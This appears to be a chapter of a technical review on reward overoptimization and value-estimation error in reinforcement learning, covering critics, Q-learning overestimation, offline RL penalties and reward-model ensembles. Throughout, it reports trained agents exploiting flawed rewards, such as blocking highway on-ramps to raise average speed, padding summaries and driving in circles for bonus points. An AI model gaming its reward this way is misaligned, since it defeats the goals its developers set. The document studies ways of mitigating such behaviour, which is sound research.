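Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same weakness in a model solving mathematics problems. They measured the real chance of success at many points in each solution by repeatedly continuing the solution from each point. This chance often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's prediction barely moved and sometimes went the wrong way. They call this *value flattening*.

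One cause lies in how critics learn. Every point in a solution gets the same training target, the final result R, and the average squared error over the solution splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second part penalizes any variation in the predictions. For a correct solution (R = 1), predictions that rise from 0.2 through 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 have a mean squared error of 0.30, while a flat 0.5 has an error of 0.25. With unlimited data, predicting the true chances of success would still minimize the error, but when a critic learns from a modest number of attempts, the penalty steadily pushes it towards flat predictions. The other cause is that neighbouring points share nearly all their text, so training on all of them repeats almost the same update.

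Li and colleagues improved the critic's predictions by training it on only three well-separated points per solution. Its error fell by 36% for predictions made 30% of the way through a solution and by 21% for those made 90% of the way through. They also trained critics on a maze game, where predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

A critic that makes nearly the same prediction at every step is harmless with λ = 1, since S minus a constant still ranks actions correctly on average. With λ near 0, such a critic is close to useless, because its prediction hardly changes until the outcome arrives, so the last action gets nearly all the credit or blame.

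Larger critics may not predict success more accurately. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, ten times at each size. The errors were similar at every size and varied widely between repetitions. Larger reward models did perform better in tests by Gao and colleagues, but those models scored finished answers, while a critic has to predict what a particular policy will do next. Even GPT-5 predicted success poorly when it had too little information about the policy. Shan and colleagues therefore have their critic generate written reasoning before its score, and they give it the policy's size and recent success rate.

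### Trusting the predictor only when it has been right

Liu and colleagues responded with a method called SCALE. Its critic predicts both future reward and eventual success. SCALE labels every step of an attempt with the attempt's final result and trains the success predictor on these labels. An action's credit is the ordinary credit based on predicted reward, plus the discounted changes in predicted success multiplied by a reliability weight.

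That weight is the product of two numbers, each limited to the range from 0 to 1. The first is the fraction by which the predictor reduces average squared error compared with always guessing the batch's success rate. The second is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictor explains. If the average prediction equals the batch's success rate, the two numbers are equal, so a predictor that halves the error gets a weight of 0.25.

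The weight also depends, though weakly, on the gap between predicted and actual success. In a batch with a 60% success rate, the weight falls from 0.25 to 0.17 if the same predictor overestimates every attempt's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The overestimate would have to reach about 35 points to bring the weight to zero.

SCALE beat the best competing training method in most comparisons. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its success rates were 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points higher on three text-based benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they were 2.2 to 4.1 points higher, with the largest gain on WebShop (83.8% against 79.7%). These figures are averages of three runs without margins of error, and another method did slightly better on some measures.

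The most informative results come from removing parts of the method. The scores below are averages over four attempts per task by an 8-billion-parameter model on BFCL-v4, which tests function calls, and AppWorld, which tests work across simulated apps.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| No reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| No success credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
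| Success credit from the immediate change only | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| No reward prediction | 29.75 | 20.18 |
| Plain PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

When λ = 0, each action is credited with only the immediate change in predicted success, and the real outcome affects only the last action's credit. This was 6.5 and 12.8 points worse than giving no success credit at all. The reliability weight added about three or four points.

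This method needs real outcomes with every batch because they enter the credit directly, train both predictions and set the reliability weight. Those outcomes also have to measure the right thing. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the benchmark can count an attempt as a success if it reaches the step limit with a score above zero, and the success predictor learned that definition. The trained agent doesn't seem to have exploited this, since its attempts became shorter on average (13.2 steps, down from 19.7).

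### Getting the outcome instead of predicting it

When a task can resume from a saved point, a developer can replace some predictions with measurements. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) does this where the critic is most likely to be wrong. Its agents periodically condense a long history into a summary that serves as a restart point, and the program runs extra attempts to the end from the selected points.

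Suppose the critic predicts an 80% chance of success at each of two points, and one attempt has passed through each. If one attempt failed and the other succeeded, the formula gives the point with the failed attempt six times the priority for the next run. New results then move that point's estimate towards the observed success rate. With one continuation, the estimate weights the observed result and the critic's prediction equally, and with three, the observed results get three-quarters of the weight.

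A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly answered 55.4% of 249 held-out search questions, compared with 48.2% for the best alternative, which trained on final results alone with the same generation budget per training step. The 90% interval for the difference is 2.4 to 12.1 points. On legal and policy questions, a 27-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 points over the same alternative, with an interval that includes zero. On those questions, the smaller model scored 56.5% when the restart points for the extra runs were chosen with the formula and 52.7% when they were chosen at random.

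After the onion score misled them, Bansal and colleagues stopped predicting and instead ran their simulated produce wholesaler to the end of the quarter. For each training example, the simulator replayed a recorded quarter up to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85, and the model then ran the business through Day 89. The four continuations in each group faced the same random events as the original run, so differences in final profit came from the decisions. Bansal and colleagues write that this closes the gap by construction, because the profit figure includes truck fees, refused deliveries and spoiled stock.

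That claim holds for costs that arise before Day 89. A continuation that starts on Day 85 has only five mornings left, too few for the restaurants' slow reaction to shortages to show. To account for this, the simulator deducts an estimate of the demand that lost customers would have brought over the following 28 days. Any outcome with a cut-off date needs a similar forecast of later effects. This one is a fixed formula, and the policy can't have shaped the data behind it.

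Real outcomes also have to be converted carefully into a training signal. Bansal and colleagues first compared continuations by their profit in dollars and gave any run that crashed a result of about −$65,000. If one of four continuations crashed, each of the others got a large positive credit just for finishing, even if it made over $3,000 less than the original run. Over the first four updates, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%. When they instead scored each continuation only on whether it beat the original run, 94% of runs finished after four updates. The two versions also differed in other details, so the crash penalty is a plausible but unproven cause of the drop.

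The policy trained on those marks became much steadier. On a business it had never seen, it withdrew protection from restaurant orders once per quarter on average, down from 5.8 times before training, and quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one. But to protect those orders it spent $11,868 a quarter on expensive emergency purchases, while GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, spent $4,190 on the same business. The trained policy's gain in profit was too small to distinguish from chance.

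Most tasks have no simulator of this kind. For assistants that advise people, Liang and colleagues proposed a less demanding substitute in 2025, called *hindsight simulation*. A language model first simulates what might happen to the user after following the advice, and the evaluator then judges the advice in light of those consequences. Without the simulation, the evaluator would have to guess the consequences, and a confident but harmful answer is most likely to be rated well when it does. However, the simulated consequences are still predictions, as are the wholesaler's rules for how customers react to shortages. Enough optimization against either would favour actions whose harms the simulation leaves out.

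## Game players and robots that learn from recorded data

The critics that Li and colleagues studied learned from the final result of each solution. An older kind of critic, common in game players and robots, learns mostly from its own estimates at later steps. Each recorded step therefore provides a training target immediately, even if the game has hours left, but an error in one estimate spreads to others.

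The standard method is Q-learning. Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Only r in the training target is a real outcome. The rest is a prediction, and the maximum selects the action with the highest estimate. This amounts to best-of-n selection, where n is the number of actions.

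### How the excess builds up

Thrun and Schwartz calculated the resulting bias in 1993. Suppose m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the highest of the m errors averages m/(m+1). Scaled back, the highest estimate is too high by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

on average. That is 0.33ε for two actions and 0.89ε for 18, the number of joystick moves on an Atari console.

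*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that the highest of several action-value estimates can be too high even when the estimation errors are not independent or uniformly distributed. If m actions are equally good, their errors sum to zero and the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). With 18 actions and C = 1, that is at least 0.24.

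Repeated updates carry the excess back to earlier situations. Each update multiplies the inflated value by γ and includes it in the estimate for the preceding situation, and taking the maximum one step further back adds more excess. If every situation offers 18 equally good actions with fresh errors and γ is 0.99, the excess is 8.5ε with ten decisions ahead and 56ε with a hundred.

Overestimates are larger in situations with many similar options than in those with few, and they grow with distance from the end. If they were equal everywhere, they would be harmless, like the shared errors in the optimizer's curse. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives Thrun and Schwartz's condition for Q-learning to miss the best policy. If the target is too high by γc, Q-learning fails when γ > 1/(1+c). Suppose a situation is worth 1. The situation one step before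 it should be worth γ, but its estimate becomes γ(1+c). Once that estimate exceeds 1, the agent prefers the situation further from the goal. With γ = 0.99, c must exceed only about 0.01. With 18 actions, errors of about ±1.1% of the goal's value are enough to reach that threshold.

### Double DQN on Atari games

DQN, a neural network, learned Atari games from screen images by Q-learning. The conditions favoured accurate value estimates, because the games are deterministic and the network is flexible enough to fit complicated values. Van Hasselt and colleagues recorded DQN's value estimates during training, then played the finished policy and measured the discounted reward it actually earned. The estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor they were so high that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and scores dropped when the estimates rose sharply.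 In Pong, DQN played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high.

Their remedy, Double DQN, separates choosing an action from valuing it:

$$r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{old}}\!\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)$$

Double DQN chooses an action with the current network and estimates its value with an older copy of that network. If the two networks' errors were independent, an action chosen because the current network overestimated it would get an unbiased estimate from the copy. DQN already kept an older copy for stability, so the change required almost nothing extra. However, the two networks are closely related. The copy is refreshed every 10,000 steps, and immediately after each refresh the networks are identical and the change has no effect.

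On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When games began from positions in a human expert's play, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, and to 116.7% after tuning. Scores fell in some games, and the score in Centipede halved.

Overestimation was still a problem ten years later. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explicitly trained two value functions instead of using an old copy of one as the second. Their method overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47 of 57 Atari games. Neither method fixes another source of error, which Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier identified in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*. The maximum can combine choices in different situations that no single setting of the network's weights could produce together, and more data does not help.

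### Actions missing from the log

A game-playing program that overrates a move tries it, gets a lower reward than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. A program trained only on a fixed log of past decisions can't correct its estimates this way. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested the effect of losing this feedback on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

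In one experiment, two agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm, on the same growing dataset. One controlled the robot, while the other only learned from the recorded data and did far worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent was trained on a million recorded steps by an expert. It soon drifted to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

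The errors come from the training target, which uses the value of the action that the *new* policy would take in the next state, s′. If the log contains no such action, the network extrapolates, and no recorded reward corrects its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*, and the policy favors actions whose values are estimated too high. Even with a large and varied log, containing every step from a million-step training run with heavy random exploration, the learner's estimates were highly unstable.

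Their remedy restricts the choice of actions. A generative model learns which actions are typical of the log in each situation and proposes n of them. A second network can adjust each proposal by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy imitates the log. With n and Φ very large, the method becomes Q-learning. The two settings therefore control how much optimization pressure the method puts on the value estimates.

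Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method learns a policy that does at least as well as the policy that produced the log, starting from any situation in the log. The proof assumes that the environment has no chance events and that the log records what happened after each situation it contains. In the experiments, the full method matched or beat the logging policy on every task, and it did much better than a demonstrator who acted at random 30% of the time. On Atari, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods trained on a fixed log did worse than the policy that had produced it, and that the strongest of these methods had stable value estimates.

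### Conservative Q-learning, term by term

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the choice of actions free and changed the estimates instead. Their method, CQL, fits Q by minimizing

$$\alpha\,E_s\!\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-E_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right]+\tfrac12\,E\!\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right].$$

The squared term is the ordinary fitting error, where the target y is the reward plus the discounted next estimate. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the highest estimates in each situation. The term with a minus sign raises the estimates of recorded actions, weighting each action by its frequency in the log, $\hat\pi_\beta$. The constant α sets the weight of these two terms relative to the fitting error.

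Suppose 80% of the logged actions are A, 20% are B and none are C, with Q estimates of 1, 1 and 2. A policy that picks actions in proportion to e^Q, as the smooth maximum implies, would take A and B 21% of the time each and C 58%. The push on each estimate is α times the log's share minus the policy's share. It raises A by 0.59α, barely changes B and lowers C by 0.58α. Because the log contains no rewards for C to counter this push, C's estimate keeps falling until the policy would hardly ever choose it.

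For recorded actions the fitting error pushes back. The two forces balance at

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right).$$

An action's estimated value falls by 9α if the policy π takes it ten times as often as it appears in the log, and rises slightly if π takes it less often than it appears there. Averaged over the policy's actions, the reduction is α times the *χ² divergence* between the policy and the log, which is the average of π/$\hat\pi_\beta$ over those actions, minus 1. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

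CQL guarantees that, in every situation in the log, the policy's average estimated value is at most its true value, so optimization uses a lower bound on the true value. With unlimited data, any positive α is enough. With limited data, chance errors can push estimates up, so α has to exceed a threshold that shrinks as records accumulate. The policy must also change slowly relative to Q, and the log must contain the actions it takes. Because the guarantee covers only the average, CQL can still overrate single actions that are common in the log. Kumar and colleagues prove the guarantee for tables of values, linear models and some neural networks, and leave the deep networks used in their experiments to future work.

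The experimental results matched the theory. On three Hopper logs, CQL's estimates were too low by 43, 11 and 7. An earlier method that keeps the policy close to the logged behavior gave estimates that were too high by 66, 1,399 and 4. Even the lowest estimate among 20 predictors was thousands too high. The table shows the returns on Hopper, where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Contents of the log | Imitation | Ordinary method | Best earlier log-based method | CQL |
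|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 9.8 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Medium policy | 29.0 | 0.8 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Expert | 109.0 | 0.7 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Medium and expert | 111.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Random and expert | 10.1 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Several policies mixed | 11.8 | 3.5 | 25.3 | 48.6 |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has its largest advantage where the log mixes good and bad behaviour. When the log combines random and expert play, imitation copies both, while CQL recovers the expert's behaviour. Trained on 1% of DQN's recorded Atari experience, CQL scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, compared with 384 for the best alternative. With 10% of the data, it trailed the best alternative in two of five games.

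### The price of staying close to the data

Kumar and colleagues also prove that CQL maximizes the policy's return in a model of the world built from the log, minus a penalty proportional to the policy's χ² divergence from the logged behavior. Consider a one-step task with two actions, one worth g more than the other. If the better action makes up half the log and the penalty's weight α equals g, the best policy under the penalty chooses that action 62.5% of the time. If the action makes up only 5% of the log, the policy chooses it 7.4% of the time, and would choose it every time only if g were at least 40α.

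CQL penalizes a rare action equally whether it is a real improvement or one that the predictor overrates. It could recover the expert from a mixed log because the log contained many expert actions. This kind of conservatism does little for a developer who hopes that a new system will find strategies its predecessor rarely tried. Making α small enough to allow those strategies would also let the overrated actions back in.

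### Penalizing distance from a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, applied a similar penalty to a different problem, in which agents can collect new experience but the reward is a flawed stand-in for the real goal. They call the stand-in an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that an existing *base policy* encounters. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed correlates with short commutes when cars drive as people do. An agent that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving, but the cars on the ramps never arrive.

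Their theorem bounds the true gain of a new policy over the base policy:

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy. The proxy splits into a part that follows the true reward, with weight r, and a remainder, with weight √(1−r²), that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, and a new policy can raise that average by at most √χ². Any proxy gain beyond what the remainder can contribute must therefore come from the true reward.

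With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² divergence of 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or 0.375. With a divergence of 9, the bound is negative, so an improvement isn't guaranteed. The bound holds only if the new policy avoids anything that the base policy never does. A positive bound means that the true gain is positive, but the theorem doesn't show that a policy with such a gain exists.

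This approach is attractive to a developer whose results arrive late because the real outcome enters through r, which describes the base policy's attempts. Those attempts may be old enough for their outcomes to be known.

The divergence here compares *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy meets each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty in language-model training, the KL penalty that behaved like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, compares only the actions. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a gain in true reward. The χ² divergence also penalizes unusual behaviour more heavily than KL does,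 because it grows with the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm.

They tested both penalties in five environments. The scores below are true rewards, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
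| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent trained without a penalty ended up worse than its base policy, while agents trained with a χ² penalty on occupancy always beat theirs. The penalty also limited improvement on the pandemic task, where the penalized agent gained 1.1 points and training on the true reward gained 9.6. But on the traffic and glucose tasks, the penalized agents achieved more than 80% of the possible gain.

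The table also overstates how well all the penalties work, because it uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward in each case. The theorem does suggest a weight, but that weight depends on r.

### When no penalty weight works

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any weight would rank an ideal policy above both a cautious policy and one that exploited the flawed reward. They trained all three in four small grid worlds, the ideal policy on the true reward and the cautious one only on safe data. The cautious policy served as the base.

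Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cautious policy is at the base and has an observed reward of 10, the ideal policy is 2 units away with a reward of 14, and the exploiting policy is 5 units away with a reward of 50. The ideal policy beats the cautious one only if the weight on the distance penalty is below 2, and beats the exploiting one only if the weight is above 12, so no weight makes the ideal policy score highest.

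Often, no penalty weight worked. In a world where a switch makes worthless rocks score ten points, none worked for any of the ten random seeds under any of the four variants of the test. In another world, a suitable weight existed for between 40% and 100% of seeds. In the tomato world, one existed for between 0% and 30%, although Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty had done well on a similar task. The two groups used different base policies, and Opryshko and colleagues ranked finished policies instead of training with the penalty. A weak base policy makes the problem worse because the ideal policy differs more from it.

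### Admitting experience only if a frozen estimator approves

Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the training data instead of tying the policy to a base. Their method first trains a reward model and a value function on a seed set of experience free of exploits. When a new step's reward is far from the reward model's prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. It briefly trains one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new step. It then plays both copies forward and scores them with the reward model and value function, which are frozen for the comparison. It keeps the new step if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other, and otherwise discards it.

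If the frozen estimator is within ε of the true return for both copies, the method never accepts a step that makes the trained copy worse by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that improves it by more than 2ε. The guarantee applies to one step at a time, so small losses could add up over many accepted steps. It also assumes that the estimator is accurate on policies that training has just produced, where predictors are least reliable.

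In the four grid worlds and three simulated robots with planted reward faults, the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faults. Much of this success came from the seed data. When Opryshko and colleagues dropped the filter and trained against a reward model frozen after the seed data, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in one run with a four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above any achievable return while true performance collapsed. Without seed training, the filter did no better than the ordinary learner.

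The method slowed training by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2 on the robots, and scoring mostly relied on the true simulator. It also can't catch faulty behavior to which the estimator already assigns a high value, such as driving in circles to collect bonus points in a racing game.

### Longer tasks for language-model agents

These results come almost entirely from games and simulated robots. The exception is Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot, which gives one answer per prompt, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. They expected the two penalties to differ once agents held conversations or used tools. Choudhury's household agent is one such agent, and his method's penalty compares actions rather than occupancy.

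Their theorem can be applied to such an agent by treating a whole attempt as a single action. The environment's replies have the same probability under both policies, so they cancel from the ratio. If the policy's χ² divergence from the base is δ at every step, the divergence over T steps is

$$(1+\delta)^T-1.$$

With δ = 0.1, that is 1.6 after ten steps and 116 after fifty. At r = 0.8, the predicted score would have to rise by 0.76 standard deviations in the ten-step task before the theorem guaranteed any true gain, and by 6.5 in the fifty-step task. A predicted chance of success can't exceed 1, so it can rarely rise that much. In the fifty-step task, a rise of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain only if δ is below about 0.027. The bound describes the worst case, so a policy with a larger δ may still improve, but the developer would not know until the outcomes arrived.

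Filtering experience avoids this compounding, but Opryshko and colleagues built their filter for learners that store and reuse old steps. Developers usually train language models by policy gradient on fresh attempts instead. Each check would also require training two copies of a model with billions of parameters and running both on a task that may have no simulator.

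## Several predictors instead of one

Conservatism and distance penalties lower the score of anything rare in past records, including real improvements. An ensemble is more selective. A developer separately trains several predictors of the same outcome, for instance from different random starting weights. Their scores should be similar where the records contain enough evidence to predict the outcome, and should vary where the records don't, because each score is then a guess. Disagreement therefore shows which scores to distrust, and an unusual attempt that all the predictors rate highly keeps its score.

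### Three ways to combine the scores

The *mean* rule averages the predictors' scores. The *minimum* rule takes the lowest, so one sceptical predictor is enough to hold a score down. The *mean minus a penalty for spread* starts from the average and subtracts more the further apart the scores lie. Here are invented scores from five predictors for three attempts:

| Attempt | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
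|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70, 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Overrated by two predictors | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.65, 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Overrated by all five | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The mean ranks the attempt that two predictors overrate above the sound one, while the other two rules rank the sound one higher. The attempt that every predictor overrates ranks first under all three rules.

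The form of the penalty matters too. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) subtract a multiple λ of the variance instead of the standard deviation. The variance of the scores in the middle row is only 0.036, so λ = 0.5, a value that worked well in their experiments, would subtract less than 0.02 and leave the overrated attempt ahead of the sound one. Reversing the order would take a λ of about 1.7. A developer whose predictors output chances of success between 0 and 1 therefore can't simply copy a λ from a reward model with a wider scale.

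### The error that averaging leaves behind

In the earlier example with plain noise, half of the apparent gain from selection was real. Keep the variance of true quality X at 1, but give each predictor two errors, each of variance 1. One is private to that predictor, and the other, C, is the same for all of them. Averaging J predictors divides the variance of the private error U by J and does nothing to C, so the real share of the gain is

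$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Var}(U)/J}=\frac{1}{2+1/J}.$$

| Predictors | Real share of the gain | Predicted score, best of 16 | True score, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 3.06 | 1.02 |
| Five, averaged | 45% | 2.62 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited number, averaged | 50% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Five, averaged, no shared error | 83% | 1.93 | 1.61 |

Five predictors help, but an unlimited number would get no further than 50%.

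Disagreement among the predictors does not reveal the shared error. The average squared distance of the five scores from their mean is 0.8 in this example, and it would still be 0.8 if the shared error were ten times as large or absent. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the general point in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Subtracting any amount from an attempt's true quality and adding the same amount to every predictor's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores alone can separate quality from shared error. Separating them requires a measurement from outside the ensemble, such as the real outcome.

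Comparing several predictors with the same outside measurement puts that measurement's luck into every measured error, where it looks just like a shared mistake. For example, if an attempt has an even chance of success, its 0-or-1 result has a variance of 0.25 from luck alone. Afrin and Shihab show that two independent measurements of the same attempt's quality remove this distortion, because the luck in one is unrelated to the luck in the other, but a business usually gets only one result per attempt.

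Correlated errors reduce the benefit of using several predictors. A common measure of what remains is the effective number of predictors, J/(1 + (J−1)ρ), where J is the number of predictors and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so five predictors are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to at most 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

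### Five predictors and a noisy artificial judge

Coste and colleagues recreated the 2022 experiment of Gao and colleagues with public models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated the answers. To imitate the frequent disagreement among human labelers, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels in one version of the data. Each ensemble had five predictors, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs. All five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same labels, differing only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the output layer.

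With best-of-n up to 12,500 answers, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) ended with a true score about 30% above the average single predictor's when the labels were clean, and about 75% above it when they were noisy. The true score never started to fall under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret, and the gains look more modest in head-to-head comparisons. With noisy labels, the ensembles' chosen answers beat a single predictor's about 58% of the time, and the three rules were within a percentage point of each other.

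The rule for combining predictors mattered more in reinforcement learning. With predictors of 7 million parameters and noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on single predictors, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty stopped overoptimization by itself, but both did when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably lower the true score. A single predictor needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the true score a lot.

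They also tracked the spread between the predictors, which Choudhury did not report for the household-agent ensemble that gave no warning. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about a fifth under the variance penalty. So disagreement between predictors can reveal some overoptimization during training. Test error did not identify the problem predictors. Of the five clean-label predictors, the one with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower error did.

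One of the paper's examples shows the limits of using an ensemble. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single predictor wrote a long paragraph repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself less, but it put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south. This is only one example, but it fits a pattern in which the ensemble removes one predictor's quirk but misses a mistake that none of the predictors can detect.

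### Which ensembles differ enough

All of Coste and colleagues' predictors shared one pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that limits how much an ensemble helps. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then trained five predictors from each copy. On ordinary test data, the 25 predictors of a given size were almost equally accurate. But when two of the largest predictors each picked the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they didn't.

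Predictors with the same pretraining also overrated each other's choices. When one of the largest predictors picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its own choices an average score of 2.88. Others from the same pretrained model gave them 2.63, and predictors from different pretrained models gave them 2.35. A developer who checked the choices with another predictor from the same pretrained model would have seen only about half the gap found with predictors from different ones.

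Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-64, summaries chosen by the mean score of five such predictors beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five predictors with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single one. The difference was much larger when reinforcement learning put strong optimization pressure on small predictors. The table gives true scores, measured by a much larger reward model, for a chatbot trained against predictors of 220 million parameters. A lower KL penalty means more optimization pressure.

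| Predictors | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five, same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five, different pretraining, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Even the best ensemble peaked and then fell, though later and less steeply. The choice of rule made little difference here. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller predictors on the summaries.

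Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for faults that every member of the ensemble rewarded. After training on the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's outputs were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. A policy trained to keep summaries factually consistent with their sources made them shorter and left out the numbers, which reduces the risk of errors. In each case, the individual members shifted the outputs in the same direction as their average did. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but their members can all extrapolate the same way far from the training data.

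The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the predictors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge instead, they found more overoptimization. They concluded that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. I think this is a better guide than the near-elimination that Coste and colleagues reported, partly because randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas people consistently prefer some kinds. In the human data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training doubled the length of the summaries.

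### Cheaper ensembles

Running five predictors takes five times as much compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including a shared network with several output layers and small add-on weight adjustments known as LoRA. In the comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles were harder to exploit than separate output layers.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merged several predictors into one. They fine-tuned the predictors from the same pretrained model, with different learning rates and data orders, and then averaged the corresponding weights. The result takes no more compute to run than a single predictor. Averaging works only because the shared pretraining keeps the predictors' weights close enough for their average to be a sensible network.

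On Reddit summaries, a policy trained on the merged predictor beat one trained on a single predictor in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a larger language model. The true score still collapsed eventually. Merging ten predictors instead of six delayed the collapse but didn't raise the peak. Merging two predictors also worked better than averaging their scores, but Ramé and colleagues didn't test larger score-averaging ensembles because of the computation they require.

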